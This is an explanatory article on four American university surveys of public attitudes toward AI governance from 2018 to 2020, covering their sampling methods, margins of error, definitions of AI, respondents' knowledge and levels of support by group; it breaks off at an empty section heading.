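# American attitudes toward AI governance in university surveys, 2018 to 2020

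## The four surveys and how they were carried out

Between January 2018 and May 2020, three universities published four large surveys of public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. Northeastern University in Boston produced two with the polling company Gallup, and the University of Oxford and the University of Wisconsin–Madison produced one each. In total, 12,391 American adults were asked what they expected of AI and what they wanted governments and companies to do about it. Many of the questions concerned AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company practices a society uses to guide how AI is built and used.

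American pollsters had touched on AI governance before, usually by asking about a single application. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the conference paper on the Oxford survey, cite work such as Michael Horowitz's 2016 study of opinion on autonomous weapons and a Pew Research Center survey on automation in everyday life. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the full report on the same survey, also cite a more general question from a 2017 Morning Consult poll, which asked Americans whether they supported further AI research. The two researchers describe the Oxford survey as new because it asked about many policy problems in identical wording and also asked about trust in the companies and agencies that would have to deal with those problems.

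Other organisations polled the public on AI governance in the same years. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked Americans in 2018 who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal reported a survey of the British public in 2019.

### Sponsors and aims

Northeastern University commissioned the first survey, and Gallup carried it out between 15 September and 10 October 2017. The title of the university's announcement of the results, *Higher education must change to prepare Americans for artificial intelligence revolution*, shows the purpose. Northeastern and Gallup published the full results in January 2018 as *Optimism and Anxiety*, with a foreword in which the university's president, Joseph Aoun, calls them "a wake-up call for higher education". Many of the 58 questions dealt with retraining: where people would go for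 it, who should pay, and whether their degrees had prepared them to work with AI. Far fewer dealt with regulation, so the survey provides little information about views on governance. A university has an obvious stake in finding that workers need more education. Gallup's control of the sampling and weighting offers some protection against a slanted result, but the choice of subjects reflects the sponsor's interest.

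The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, conducted the Oxford survey. Allan Dafoe directed the center, and Baobao Zhang was a research affiliate there and a doctoral candidate in political science at Yale. The polling company YouGov questioned 2,000 adults for them online from 6 to 14 June 2018. Two philanthropies paid for the research: the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Zhang and Dafoe reasoned that public opinion had shaped American policy on immigration, trade and climate change, and they expected it to gain influence over AI policy too. They aimed for breadth over depth and described their findings as "more suggestive than conclusive". The questionnaire also reflected the center's research interests, with questions about an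 arms race with China and machines that match human workers, which a commercial pollster might well have left out.

Zhang and Dafoe published their results in a report in January 2019 and a conference paper dated 1 January 2020. The report contains the questionnaire and raw answer counts, and the paper concentrates on policy problems and trust. The data and analysis code are in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. Zhang and Dafoe had also run a pilot in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks.

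The second Northeastern–Gallup survey, reported in Northeastern University and Gallup's *Facing the Future* (2019), expanded to cover Canada and the United Kingdom as well as the United States. In the United States, 4,394 people responded in April and May 2019, according to Campus Technology's *Survey* (2019). Times Higher Education's *Lack of public confidence in AI readiness an 'opportunity' for HE* (2019) puts the other two national samples at about 3,000 each. The aim was nearly the same as in the first survey, and Gallup's web page for the study, also titled *Facing the Future*, offers colleges and universities "actionable findings" on training for an economy with AI in it. The page also mentions interviews with human resources chiefs at 10 large corporations, conducted alongside the survey.

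*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey by a research group on science, media and the public in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Department of Life Sciences Communication. The university's research office supported the work with money from the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation. YouGov questioned 2,700 adults online in February and March 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading in the United States. The researchers wanted to know how lay people perceive AI, so they tested factual knowledge and asked about attention to science news as well as opinions. They published the report in May 2020 and updated it in April 2022.

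### A random sample by post

For its first survey, Gallup used address-based sampling, drawing households at random from the US Postal Service's list of addresses. It mailed questionnaires in English and Spanish, then sent reminder postcards. Within each household, it chose the adult whose birthday came next. Otherwise, the person who opens the mail, or the one most interested in technology, would tend to answer for the whole household.

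Gallup's method selects people regardless of their interest in AI or whether they have an internet connection, which is its strength. Its weakness is that recipients choose whether to return the questionnaire, and the sample sizes in the methods note show that returns were uneven. Only 461 of the 3,297 respondents (14%) were between 18 and 35, an age group that makes up roughly three in ten American adults. About half of the respondents had a bachelor's degree, compared with about a third of all adults.

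Gallup dealt with this by weighting, that is, by counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. It weighted the returns to national figures for gender, age, education, race, Hispanic ethnicity and region. Education alone gives an idea of the size of the correction. If half of the sample has a degree and a third of the population does, each respondent without a degree has to count about twice as much as each respondent with one. (The real weights adjust for several traits at once, so no single respondent's weight follows from this sum.)

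Weighting assumes that the young people who completed a long paper questionnaire about AI have similar views to the young people who did not return it. Researchers cannot check this from the returned questionnaires alone. People without an address on the postal file cannot be selected.

The figure of 2,871 employed respondents in Gallup's methods note looks wrong. It would be 87% of the sample, but only about six in ten American adults had jobs at the time, and the note's white-collar and blue-collar groups add up to 1,611.

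### Two kinds of online panel

The other three surveys ran online, with people who had already agreed to take part in polls. How those people were recruited makes a large difference.

Gallup drew the American sample for its second survey from the Gallup Panel. According to Gallup's note to a 2024 study, it recruits members by phoning random numbers or writing to random addresses, and volunteers cannot sign up on their own. Selection is therefore partly random, and Gallup bases its weights on each member's probability of entering the panel, then corrects for non-response. But some people refuse to join, others leave later, and others ignore a particular survey.

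YouGov works the other way round. Its panel consists of volunteers, and the company then picks from among them a set of people who resemble a random sample, in other words a matched online panel. YouGov (2024) describes its approach in a later poll as selection from an "opt-in Internet panel using sample matching". For the Oxford survey, Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A* gives the procedure in some detail:

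1. YouGov built a target from the 2016 American Community Survey, a very large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. It divided the census respondents into groups and drew people at random within each. The result was a list of anonymous profiles, with traits but no opinions.
2. It interviewed 2,387 members of its own panel.
3. It matched these people to the target on gender, age, race and education, kept the 2,000 who fitted best and discarded the other 387 interviews, about 16% of the total.
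4. It put the 2,000 and the target list together and used a logistic regression to estimate, from age, gender, race or ethnicity, years of education and region, how likely a person with given traits was to come from the target list. This estimate is the propensity score. YouGov cut the scores into ten bands, each holding a tenth of the target, and weighted the respondents to the same proportions. If 8% of the respondents fell in a band, for instance, each of them would count 1.25 times.
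5. It adjusted the weights once more, to how people had voted in the 2016 presidential election and to every combination of gender, four age groups, four racial groups and four levels of education. That makes 128 combinations, with fewer than 16 respondents in each on average.

The Oxford sample resembles the country much more closely than the postal returns did. Even before weighting, 31% of the Oxford respondents had a four-year college degree and 35% were between 18 and 37. Yet a good match on these traits does not guarantee a match on others. The method works if people who join online panels have the same views on AI as people of the same age, sex, race and education who do not join.

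Of the 2,000 Oxford respondents, 735 (37%) reported experience in computer science or programming, which seems high for American adults in general. Many may have interpreted the question broadly, but online survey panels may also attract technically minded people, and neither the matching nor the weighting took programming experience into account. Since people with that experience were more favourable to AI, the survey may overstate support somewhat.

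The Wisconsin survey shares these strengths and weaknesses, because YouGov matched its respondents on the same four traits. Calice and colleagues report a completion rate of 41.3%, but this rate covers only people already on a volunteer panel. It doesn't measure how many Americans would have answered if YouGov had contacted them at random.

The second Northeastern–Gallup survey combined random and volunteer samples. Its American respondents came from the randomly recruited Gallup Panel, while its Canadian and British respondents were volunteers from the survey company Dynata. Gallup weighted all three samples by gender, age and region, and the American sample also by race, Hispanic ethnicity and education. Some of the difference between Americans and the others may therefore come from the sampling. Comparing the first American survey with the second raises a similar but milder problem, because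 respondents answered the first on paper and the second on screen.

### Margins of error

The margin of error is the range around a result that reflects chance in who ended up in the sample. At the usual 95% level, if pollsters drew a great many random samples and put such a range around each result, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true figure for the population. For a percentage, the simplest version is

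margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people who answered. The margin is widest when p is one half. For the full Oxford sample of 2,000 that gives 2.2 percentage points either way.

Many Oxford questions did not go to the full sample, because Zhang and Dafoe kept the questionnaire short by showing each person a random selection of items. For trust in organisations, each respondent rated 5 out of 15, so about 667 people (2,000 × 5/15) rated each organisation. For a result of 50%, the margin of error is 3.8 points. When two organisations are compared, their uncertainties combine, so a gap must reach about 5.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Neighbours in a ranking of organisations by trust are often closer together than that, so their order may be due to chance.

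The margin of error is larger for small groups. Only 195 respondents had a degree in computer science or engineering, which gives a margin of 7 points on a question that all of them answered. About 65 of them would have rated any one organisation, which gives a margin of 12 points.

The figure of 667 is an expected count, and actual counts vary. Each respondent also rated 5 of 13 policy problems. Between 738 and 807 people rated each problem, against an expected 769, which is about as much variation as chance would produce. Counts varied far more in a question on global risks, where each respondent again rated 5 of 15 items. In that question, 1,073 people rated food crises and only 573 rated harmful consequences of AI. Random selection would very rarely produce counts so far from 667, so something other than chance probably affected the selection of those items.

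None of these calculations accounts for weighting, which makes a sample less precise because a few heavily weighted respondents have more influence on the result. Gallup's published margins for the first survey do account for it. For the 590 respondents in the eastern states, the simple formula gives a margin of 4.0 points, while Gallup published 6, which is more than a third wider even after allowing for rounding. Weighting probably widened the Oxford survey's margin by less, since matching had already brought the sample close to the census figures.

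The surveys differ on whether results from a volunteer panel should have a margin of error. In their 2019 report, Northeastern University and Gallup explain that a margin of sampling error requires a random sample, so they give none for Canada or the United Kingdom, where the results carry an unknown error that "cannot be measured". By that standard, the Oxford and Wisconsin surveys would have no margin either. Zhang and Dafoe nonetheless report 95% margins throughout, as is common with matched panels. This is defensible on the assumption that matching and weighting have made the volunteers behave like a random sample. The margin then covers only chance variation and leaves out any error from the kind of people who join panels, so it is best treated as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

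Comparisons within the Oxford sample are more reliable. Several of its questions were survey experiments, in which YouGov randomly gave respondents different wordings or texts, so differences in their answers can be traced to what they read. This is true regardless of how the respondents came to join the panel, but the same wording might not have the same effect on people outside it.

### Pre-registration and "don't know" answers

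Zhang and Dafoe pre-registered their analysis by filing a plan on the Open Science Framework, a public website for research records, before they analysed the data. Pre-registration is meant to prevent p-hacking, which is trying one analysis after another until something passes the conventional test of statistical significance. The danger is real in a survey with dozens of questions and 11 ways of dividing up the respondents. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests where no true differences exist, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

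Zhang and Dafoe write in the 2020 paper that the plan covered "nearly all" of the analysis. They label the one unplanned part, on whether trust in institutions predicts support for AI, as exploratory. Pre-registration constrains how researchers analyze the answers, but it does not affect whether the questions were well worded or the respondents representative.

Almost every Oxford question had a "don't know" option, and on many questions more than 10% of respondents chose it. The published percentages show these respondents as a separate group. For averages and regressions, Zhang and Dafoe replaced each "don't know" or missing answer with the weighted average of the whole sample. Where such answers exceeded 10%, they also added a variable marking them to the analysis, and in the survey experiments they checked whether one version of a question produced more of them than another.

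Replacing "don't know" answers with the whole sample's average keeps everyone in the analysis, but it can make a group look more like everyone else than its stated opinions suggest. Suppose the whole sample averages 2.4 on some scale, and a quarter of one group don't know while the rest average 2.8. After the replacement, the group's average is 2.7. The filled-in answers also reduce the spread of the data. If they make up 12% of all answers, a simple margin of error around the average is about 12% narrower than one based only on the people who gave an opinion.

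The other teams treated undecided respondents differently. On the Wisconsin agreement questions, respondents chose among seven points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "neither/nor" in the middle, and the results show no separate "don't know". In several of the main Northeastern–Gallup results, substantive answers account for all respondents. A person who had never thought about AI could say so in the Oxford survey, would probably have chosen the midpoint in the Wisconsin survey, and had to take a side or leave the question blank in the Gallup survey. This alone can produce differences of several points between the surveys, even where the questions look alike.

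The margins of error in the table are the simple ones for a result of 50%, not adjusted for weighting. For the two YouGov samples, they also assume that matching worked.

| Survey | Fieldwork | US adults | Sample | Run by | Sponsor or funder | Simple margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Northeastern–Gallup | 15 Sept–10 Oct 2017 | 3,297 | Random postal addresses | Gallup | Northeastern University | ±1.7 points |
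| Oxford | 6–14 June 2018 | 2,000 | Matched online panel | YouGov, for the Center for the Governance of AI | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund; Good Ventures | ±2.2 points |
| Second Northeastern–Gallup | April–May 2019 | 4,394 | Randomly recruited panel, online | Gallup | Northeastern University | ±1.5 points |
| Wisconsin | Feb–March 2020 | 2,700 | Matched online panel | YouGov, for the University of Wisconsin–Madison | The university, with Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation money | ±1.9 points |

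## What respondents understood by artificial intelligence

Few Americans surveyed felt that they knew much about AI. In the Wisconsin survey, Calice and colleagues asked people how informed they were about the regulatory and legal questions AI raises, and only 9.7% answered "mostly" or "very" informed. The researchers also asked the same people what they thought of AI and whom they trusted to develop it. The meaning of these answers depends partly on what people understood AI to be, and partly on whether someone can hold an opinion about governing a technology they know little about.

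### The definitions in the questionnaires

For their first survey, Northeastern University and Gallup defined AI as "computers, robots or other technology that can accomplish tasks humans can do", and added that it can also learn and do things people may be unable to do. Taken literally, the first part of this definition includes dishwashers. In a news report, the New Straits Times (2018) acknowledged that the definition might feel "overly broad". A broad definition probably makes AI seem more familiar and less alarming, but mentioning robots may have had the opposite effect by reminding respondents of factory work and lost jobs, which were among the survey's main subjects.

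Zhang and Dafoe told the Oxford respondents that AI means "computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence" and can do this "without explicit human instructions". Each person then saw five current uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of 14: translating languages, predicting Google searches, identifying people from photos, diagnosing diseases, predicting who is at risk of disease, helping run factories and warehouses, blocking spam, playing computer games, helping with legal research, sorting photos and videos, detecting plagiarism, spotting abusive messages, predicting what people will buy, and predicting what they will watch.

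There are 2,002 ways to draw five examples from 14, or about one set per respondent, so no single example could sway the overall result much. Because the draw was random, the effect of an example can also be measured by comparing the roughly 714 people who would have seen it with the 1,286 who would not. A difference in support of about 4.5 percentage points between the two groups would be hard to attribute to chance.

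Most of the 14 uses on the list are helpful or harmless, and showing each respondent a random selection does not correct that slant. None involves weapons, sentencing or hiring, which the same questionnaire later presented as policy problems. The two uses most likely to worry people are probably identifying people from photos and running factories and warehouses. About 40% of respondents would have seen neither of these, while about 60% would have seen at least one of the two medical uses. The list therefore probably raised support for AI somewhat, although the phrase about acting without human instructions may have lowered it.

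Respondents to the Oxford survey rated "harmful consequences of artificial intelligence" as a global risk at the beginning, before they received a definition of AI, so they had to rely on their own idea of it.

The Wisconsin researchers showed their definition throughout the survey. The definition's second sentence matches Oxford's word for word, but no list of uses followed it, so respondents had to think of their own examples. That alone could make support for AI differ between the two surveys.

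All three definitions compare machines with people. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) cites a 2019 survey in which 72% of AI researchers instead preferred definitions based on mathematical problem-solving and technical function. A technical definition would have meant little to most of the public, but the pollsters' definitions may have encouraged people to picture something human-like.

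### The experiment with four terms

Before giving any definition, Zhang and Dafoe tested what people associated with four terms: AI, automation, robotics and machine learning (a method by which software learns patterns from data). They gave each respondent one of the terms at random. The respondent then ticked the products they thought used that technology from a list of ten, all of which use AI or machine learning.

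People who received the term "AI" ticked 4.6 of the ten products on average. Of these, 63% ticked virtual assistants such as Siri and 64% social robots, but only 36% ticked Google Search and 28% Netflix or Amazon recommendations. The table gives the weighted percentages for seven of the products under three of the terms.

| Product | AI (493 people) | Automation (513) | Machine learning (508) |
|---|---|---|---|
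| Virtual assistants | 63% | 67% | 59% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% |
| Smart speakers | 55% | 61% | 47% |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36% | 44% | 35% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 45% | 33% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% |

Answers differed by term for nine of the ten products, all except social robots, so respondents evidently did not treat the four terms as synonyms. Because Zhang and Dafoe ran ten tests, they counted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.005, a tenth of the usual threshold. Respondents were about 10 percentage points more likely to say that Google Search uses machine learning than that it uses AI, although machine learning is the more technical term.

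Zhang and Dafoe offer three explanations for the low figures, one of which is inattention. Even among people who received the term "robotics", only 68% ticked industrial robots and 62% ticked social robots, although both names include the word "robots". To check, they looked at how long each person took to complete the survey and how far that time was from the median of 13 minutes. In their regression, each extra minute adds 0.14 products to a person's total, and each minute of distance from the median subtracts 0.14. The two effects combine for people faster than the median, so rushing explains some of the missing ticks. Someone who finished in five minutes would tick about 2.2 fewer products than someone who took 13. The effects cancel out for slower people, so leaving the survey open for hours seems to make no difference.

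Respondents' beliefs, rather than inattention, must explain why they identified some products as AI much more often than others. YouGov shuffled the order of the products, so a careless respondent was as likely to skip virtual assistants as film recommendations, yet the two were 35 points apart.

Another explanation is low awareness. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI, and an Ipsos MORI survey from the same year in which only 9% of the British public had heard of "machine learning". If Americans were no more familiar with that term than the British, most of the 45% who connected machine learning with Google Search must have relied on the everyday meaning of the two words.

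The last explanation is the "AI effect", people's tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes common. The low figure for recommendations fits this explanation well, since Gallup found in the first Northeastern survey that 72% of Americans used streaming services and 85% used at least one of six products with elements of AI. Virtual assistants fit it less well, because nearly half of Americans (47%) already used one on their phones and most people still counted them as AI.

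In her 2021 chapter, Zhang points out that several of the high-scoring products also interact socially with people. She cites a British survey in which 42% of respondents described AI as computers doing tasks that resemble human thinking, and 25% mentioned robots. Human likeness would explain the high scores for virtual assistants and social robots, and novelty would explain those for driverless cars and drones, so the two together explain the pattern better than either alone.

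Two people can answer the same question about AI governance with different technologies in mind. Someone picturing a talking robot may want stricter rules than someone picturing a spam filter. This confusion persisted after these surveys. When a later YouGov poll gave Americans ten options for what first came to mind as AI, 20% chose robotic automation and 13% chose text-generation tools.

### How much people knew

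Calice and colleagues tested knowledge directly with nine statements, which respondents could mark as definitely or likely true, definitely or likely false, or "don't know". On average, respondents got about 4 of the 9 right. Six or more correct answers came from 24.3% of respondents and three or fewer from 39.0%, while 13.4% knew "nothing at all", which presumably means a score of zero.

These scores are hard to interpret. Guessing every time would give an average of 4.5 correct answers, which is better than the real result, because many respondents answered "don't know". Based on the published percentages, the average respondent got 3.9 statements right and 2.4 wrong, and answered "don't know" to 2.7. When respondents did choose true or false, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the answers counted as correct is also doubtful. The researchers treated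 it as true that companies were road testing self-driving cars in all 50 states, though most testing took place in a smaller number of states, such as California and Arizona.

Respondents did worst on questions about the history of AI and about the law. Only 27.6% knew that AI research began before the 2000s. About 42% answered "don't know" when asked whether President Trump had signed an executive order on AI research, and about the same share did when asked whether federal law bars banks from using AI in lending decisions. Federal law does not bar this. On the lending question, 29.4% answered correctly and 29.0% incorrectly.

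Respondents did best on the question about policing, where 63.3% correctly said that police use of AI can lead to the systematic targeting of particular neighbourhoods. In another question, however, 52.3% said they knew little or nothing about police departments using algorithms to predict crime. At least 15.6% of respondents must therefore have answered correctly despite reporting little or no knowledge of the subject, probably by reasoning from what they already thought about the police.

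People's ratings of their own knowledge vary widely with the question. In the Wisconsin survey, 12.1% felt mostly or very informed about the science behind AI and 13.1% about its effects on society. In the first Northeastern–Gallup survey, 64% of white-collar workers and 51% of blue-collar workers claimed an "excellent" or "good" understanding of AI. Some of the gap may come from Gallup's broad definition, which makes AI seem more familiar, and some from the answer choices. Many respondents who chose "somewhat informed" in the Wisconsin survey might have called their understanding good.

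### The argument that the answers are not opinions

Political scientists call an answer a non-attitude when the person giving it had no opinion before being asked. The classic account is *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), which used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and found that many of them changed sides on policy questions. The changes nearly cancelled out, and answers given four years apart agreed about as well as answers given two years apart. If people had been changing their minds, the differences should have grown with time. Converse concluded that many had no position and were choosing more or less at random.

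Applied to AI governance, the argument goes like this:

1. Most Americans had thought little about how to govern AI. In the Wisconsin survey, 65.5% felt mostly or entirely uninformed about its regulatory and legal questions.
2. People who take part in a survey usually answer the questions, whether or not they have thought about the subject.
3. Someone without a settled view has to make up an answer on the spot, at random or from whatever comes to mind.
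4. What comes to mind depends on the definition, the examples, the previous question and recent news.
5. So a large part of the reported opinion on AI governance comes from the questionnaire and its timing, and other wording or another month could have produced different percentages.

The third step has two versions. People may choose blindly or, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue, they may answer from the thoughts most accessible in memory at that moment, which need not add up to a fixed attitude. Their account fits the AI surveys better, because nearly everyone has seen a film about robots or worried about their privacy online. It implies that an Oxford respondent who had just read about AI diagnosing skin cancer might support AI more than an otherwise identical person who had just read about AI identifying people from photos.

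The second step is weaker here than in Converse's interviews. In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, Berinsky criticises Zaller and Feldman for leaving out the social side of an interview, in which people may adjust their answers to suit the interviewer. Respondents to the AI surveys filled in questionnaires on paper or on a screen, so they had no interviewer to impress, though they may still have disliked leaving a question unanswered.

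*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a study of the same interviews from 1956 to 1960, rejects the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. It mainly argues that people whose answers vary can still have a true attitude. Someone mildly in favour of regulation might choose "somewhat agree" one month and "neither" the next without changing their view.

People can also have opinions about governance without technical knowledge, just as they can want medicines checked for safety without knowing any chemistry. This is a stronger reason to accept their answers to broad questions, such as whether AI needs oversight, than to accept their answers about which body should provide it.

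Regular differences between groups are further evidence that respondents did not all answer at random. In the Oxford survey, 58% of people with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, compared with 31% of those without. If everyone had answered at random, the two groups would have shown about the same support. Random answers make such differences look smaller, so if 40% of each group had guessed, the 27-point gap would mean a gap of 45 points among the rest.

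The regular difference between groups rules out the idea that the answers are pure noise. It is weaker evidence against Zaller and Feldman's argument that people answer from whatever thoughts come to mind first, since those thoughts will differ between programmers and other people. Converse observed that political choices can follow social lines even when many people have no coherent understanding of the reasons. The difference may therefore reflect a general feeling about technology rather than a particular view of AI.

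The other evidence against the argument is that many people said they had no opinion when given the option. In the Oxford survey, "don't know" answers were more common on less familiar subjects. Their share was 5% on the likelihood of natural disasters, 10% on support for developing AI, and about 25% on whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. When asked about trust in institutions to manage AI, 13% answered "don't know" about the federal government and 21% about non-government scientific organisations. The share of "don't know" answers also affects how Americans compare with Europeans on the careful management of AI.

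Even so, 10% is much smaller than the two-thirds of Wisconsin respondents who felt uninformed about the legal questions, so many people with little knowledge must have answered anyway. Undecided people in the Wisconsin survey could choose only the midpoint, and 41.9% of respondents chose it when asked whether AI is morally acceptable. The published figures don't show how many of them had weighed the question and how many had no view.

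## Support for developing AI and optimism about its effects

In the Oxford survey of June 2018, 41% of Americans supported the development of AI, 22% opposed it, 28% neither supported nor opposed it, and 10% answered "don't know". Two other surveys from the period measured related but different attitudes. In the Wisconsin survey, 45.0% supported the use of AI, and in the first Northeastern–Gallup survey, 77% expected AI to have a positive effect on work and life.

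Supporting the development of AI is different from being optimistic about its effects. A person can expect AI to do more harm than good and still want American laboratories to develop it before foreign ones do, or expect it to make the country richer and still oppose it because it threatens their own job.

### Developing AI and using it

The Oxford question was "How much do you support or oppose the development of AI?", with five answers from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Zhang and Dafoe report that only 12.6% of respondents strongly supported development and 8.9% strongly opposed it. Excluding "don't know" answers, the average response was a quarter of a step from the midpoint toward support.

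Calice and colleagues instead asked people how far they agreed with the statement "Overall, I support the use of AI". More than half of those who agreed did so only "somewhat". Some respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says (acquiescence), so this format may have raised the Wisconsin figure, while the list of mostly harmless uses may have raised the Oxford one.

The two surveys' results differ largely because only Oxford offered a "don't know" option. Among Oxford respondents who did not choose it, 45% supported AI, 24% opposed it and 31% did neither. The Wisconsin figures are 45.0%, 21.8% and 33.2%. The surveys asked different questions, so such a close match must be partly luck, but there is no sign in these results that Americans supported developing AI more than using it, or that opinion changed much between 2018 and 2020.

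On other statements in the Wisconsin survey, 53.3% of respondents supported AI research and 50.0% agreed that AI is useful for society, but only 38.3% agreed that it is morally acceptable. Disagreement was similar, at 17.1% for research and 19.9% for moral acceptability. Most of the difference in support came from more respondents choosing the midpoint on moral acceptability. A poll can therefore show majority or minority support depending on which statement it uses, even when opposition barely changes.

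The 2017 Morning Consult poll found similar support for continuing AI research (51%) but much more opposition (31%). The remaining 18% gave other answers, compared with 29.7% who chose the midpoint in Wisconsin. Support was lowest for the most advanced AI, with 31% of Oxford respondents in favour of developing machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human.

### Why the 77% misleads

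Northeastern University and Gallup asked people whether AI would fundamentally change how people work and live in the next ten years, and 76% agreed or strongly agreed. The published result on whether AI's effect would be good or bad covers only this group. Of these people, 77% expected a mostly or very positive effect. As a share of all adults, that is

0.76 × 0.77 = 0.585

or about 59%. Another 17% of adults expected a negative effect, and the remaining 24% are missing from the result. If all of the missing people were optimists, the true share would be about 83%. But a person who doubts that AI will change much has little reason to predict a large benefit, so the true figure is probably nearer to 59%.

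The published results also show almost no answers in the middle. The question mentions an effect that is "neither positive nor negative", but the remaining column in the results is labeled "no impact" and contains fewer than 0.5% of respondents. In the Oxford and Wisconsin surveys, about three in ten people chose the midpoint. The label may explain the difference. Someone who has just agreed that AI will fundamentally change life can hardly say it will have no impact, and someone who expects equal amounts of good and bad has no suitable answer. Many people with mixed feelings may have chosen "mostly positive" instead.

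Northeastern University and Gallup state in their summary that the 77% covers only some respondents, although the heading above it calls Americans "largely optimistic". Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report omits this restriction, giving the 77% as a share of all Americans and citing it as an example of the "cautious optimism" in other polls. The corrected figure of 59% would have been closer to their own result.

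Two better measures of optimism come from the same Gallup questionnaire and cover all adults. 79% said AI's effect on their own lives so far was mostly or very positive, and 74% expected a positive effect on their lives in ten years. Northeastern University and Gallup published only the positive share, so the other 21% and 26% may include people with neutral views as well as negative ones. The answers about the present probably reflect satisfaction with familiar products, such as navigation apps and streaming services, which the survey also asked about.

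Adults were less optimistic about self-driving vehicles. Only 25% said they were likely to use a fully self-driving car, 23% said they would be comfortable riding in one every day, and 20% would be comfortable sharing the road with self-driving trucks.

### Risk and benefit

Calice and colleagues asked separately how risky and how beneficial AI was likely to be for democratic society, for most Americans and for respondents themselves, so respondents did not have to choose between risk and benefit. The five possible answers ranged from "not at all" to "very". The table shows how much the results change if "somewhat", the middle answer, counts as a yes.

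| AI's effect on | At least somewhat risky | Mostly or very risky | At least somewhat beneficial | Mostly or very beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic society | 76.1% | 32.8% | 65.0% | 18.7% |
| Most Americans | 73.8% | 29.4% | 68.3% | 19.7% |
| The respondent personally | 62.2% | 22.9% | 59.4% | 17.9% |

Calice and colleagues conclude that a majority saw both risks and benefits. This is likely, but the percentages do not prove it, because the majority who saw risks and the majority who saw benefits may have been partly different people. For democratic society, the two majorities were 76.1% and 65.0%, so at least 41.1% of respondents (76.1 + 65.0 − 100) saw both. If the two answers were unrelated, about half did.

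Counting "somewhat" as a yes also overstates how decided the public was, since people without an opinion may pick the middle answer. With those answers excluded, the expected risks clearly outweigh the expected benefits, especially for democratic society. People also expected less risk and less benefit for themselves than for other Americans.

The Wisconsin questions on particular effects had similar results. Respondents rated the likelihood of five benefits and five harms, and more of them considered each harm likely or certain than any benefit. The top two benefits were help in fighting terrorism, which 36.9% considered likely or certain, and better health, at 34.5%. Among the harms, 49.9% expected AI to threaten personal liberties and 64.6% expected it to give some people too much power. While 69.0% agreed that AI would have unintended consequences, only 20.2% agreed that society was prepared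 for its effects.

### Who supported AI

Support rose steeply with education and income, and the two YouGov surveys agree closely on how much.

| Group | Support developing AI (Oxford) | Support using AI (Wisconsin) |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 29% | 34.7% |
| Four-year college degree | 57% | 58.0% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 33% | 38.2% |
| Household income over $100,000 | 59% | 61.5% |

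The summary at the front of the Wisconsin report swaps two figures for college graduates. It puts their support for AI at 81.9% and the share expecting unintended consequences at 58.0%, but the detailed tables show the reverse. The tables must be right, because if 81.9% of graduates had supported AI, support in the whole sample would have been well above 45.0%. The tables show that 58.0% of graduates supported AI, while 81.9% expected unintended consequences, compared with 57.4% of people with a high school education or less. High earners combined the two views in the same way, so people who favoured AI had not simply overlooked its dangers.

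Less educated Americans were more often neutral about developing AI than opposed to it. In the Wisconsin survey, support was 23 points lower among people with a high school education or less than among college graduates. More neutral answers account for 14 of those points, and more opposition accounts for 9. The split by income was almost identical.

Men were more favourable than women in the Oxford survey, by 47% to 35%. The widest gap apart from education was 27 points, between people with and without "computer science or programming experience". The group with experience made up more than a third of the sample because it included anyone who had taken even one college course in computer science, as 501 of the 2,000 respondents had. Only 222 reported programming experience as such.

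Many of these traits go together, since graduates earn more and are more likely to have studied computing. To separate them, Zhang and Dafoe used a multiple linear regression, which in outline is

support = a + b₁ × (male) + b₂ × (college graduate) + b₃ × (computing experience) + …

Each trait is coded as 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient b₁, for instance, estimates the difference in support between men and women who are alike on everything else in the equation. The difference is measured in standard deviations, and one standard deviation here is about 1.1 steps on the five-point scale.

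Computing experience had the largest coefficient, at 0.30, or about a third of a step. Being a Democrat rather than a Republican added 0.20, a college degree 0.18 and being male 0.17. Having an income above $100,000 rather than below $30,000 added 0.16, as did having no religion rather than being Christian. People aged 38 to 72 were slightly less favourable than younger adults, and race made almost no difference.

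The six positive differences add up to 1.3 steps, enough to separate a neutral person from a mild supporter, but few people have all six traits. Judging by the F-statistic, a measure of overall fit, the whole regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in support, so most disagreement about AI was between people who were alike in these traits.

In Calice and colleagues' survey, 55.1% of Democrats and 40.4% of Republicans supported the use of AI, a wider gap than Oxford found between men and women. Calice and colleagues call AI "relatively non-partisan", which understates this gap but does fit perceived risk, since 75.0% of Democrats and 76.3% of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for democratic society. More Democrats (71.3%) than Republicans (61.2%) expected benefits. Independents had the lowest support (33.9%), mainly because 41.9% of them chose the midpoint,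 and they were less likely than Republicans to oppose AI.

### Whether exposure to automation explains the gaps

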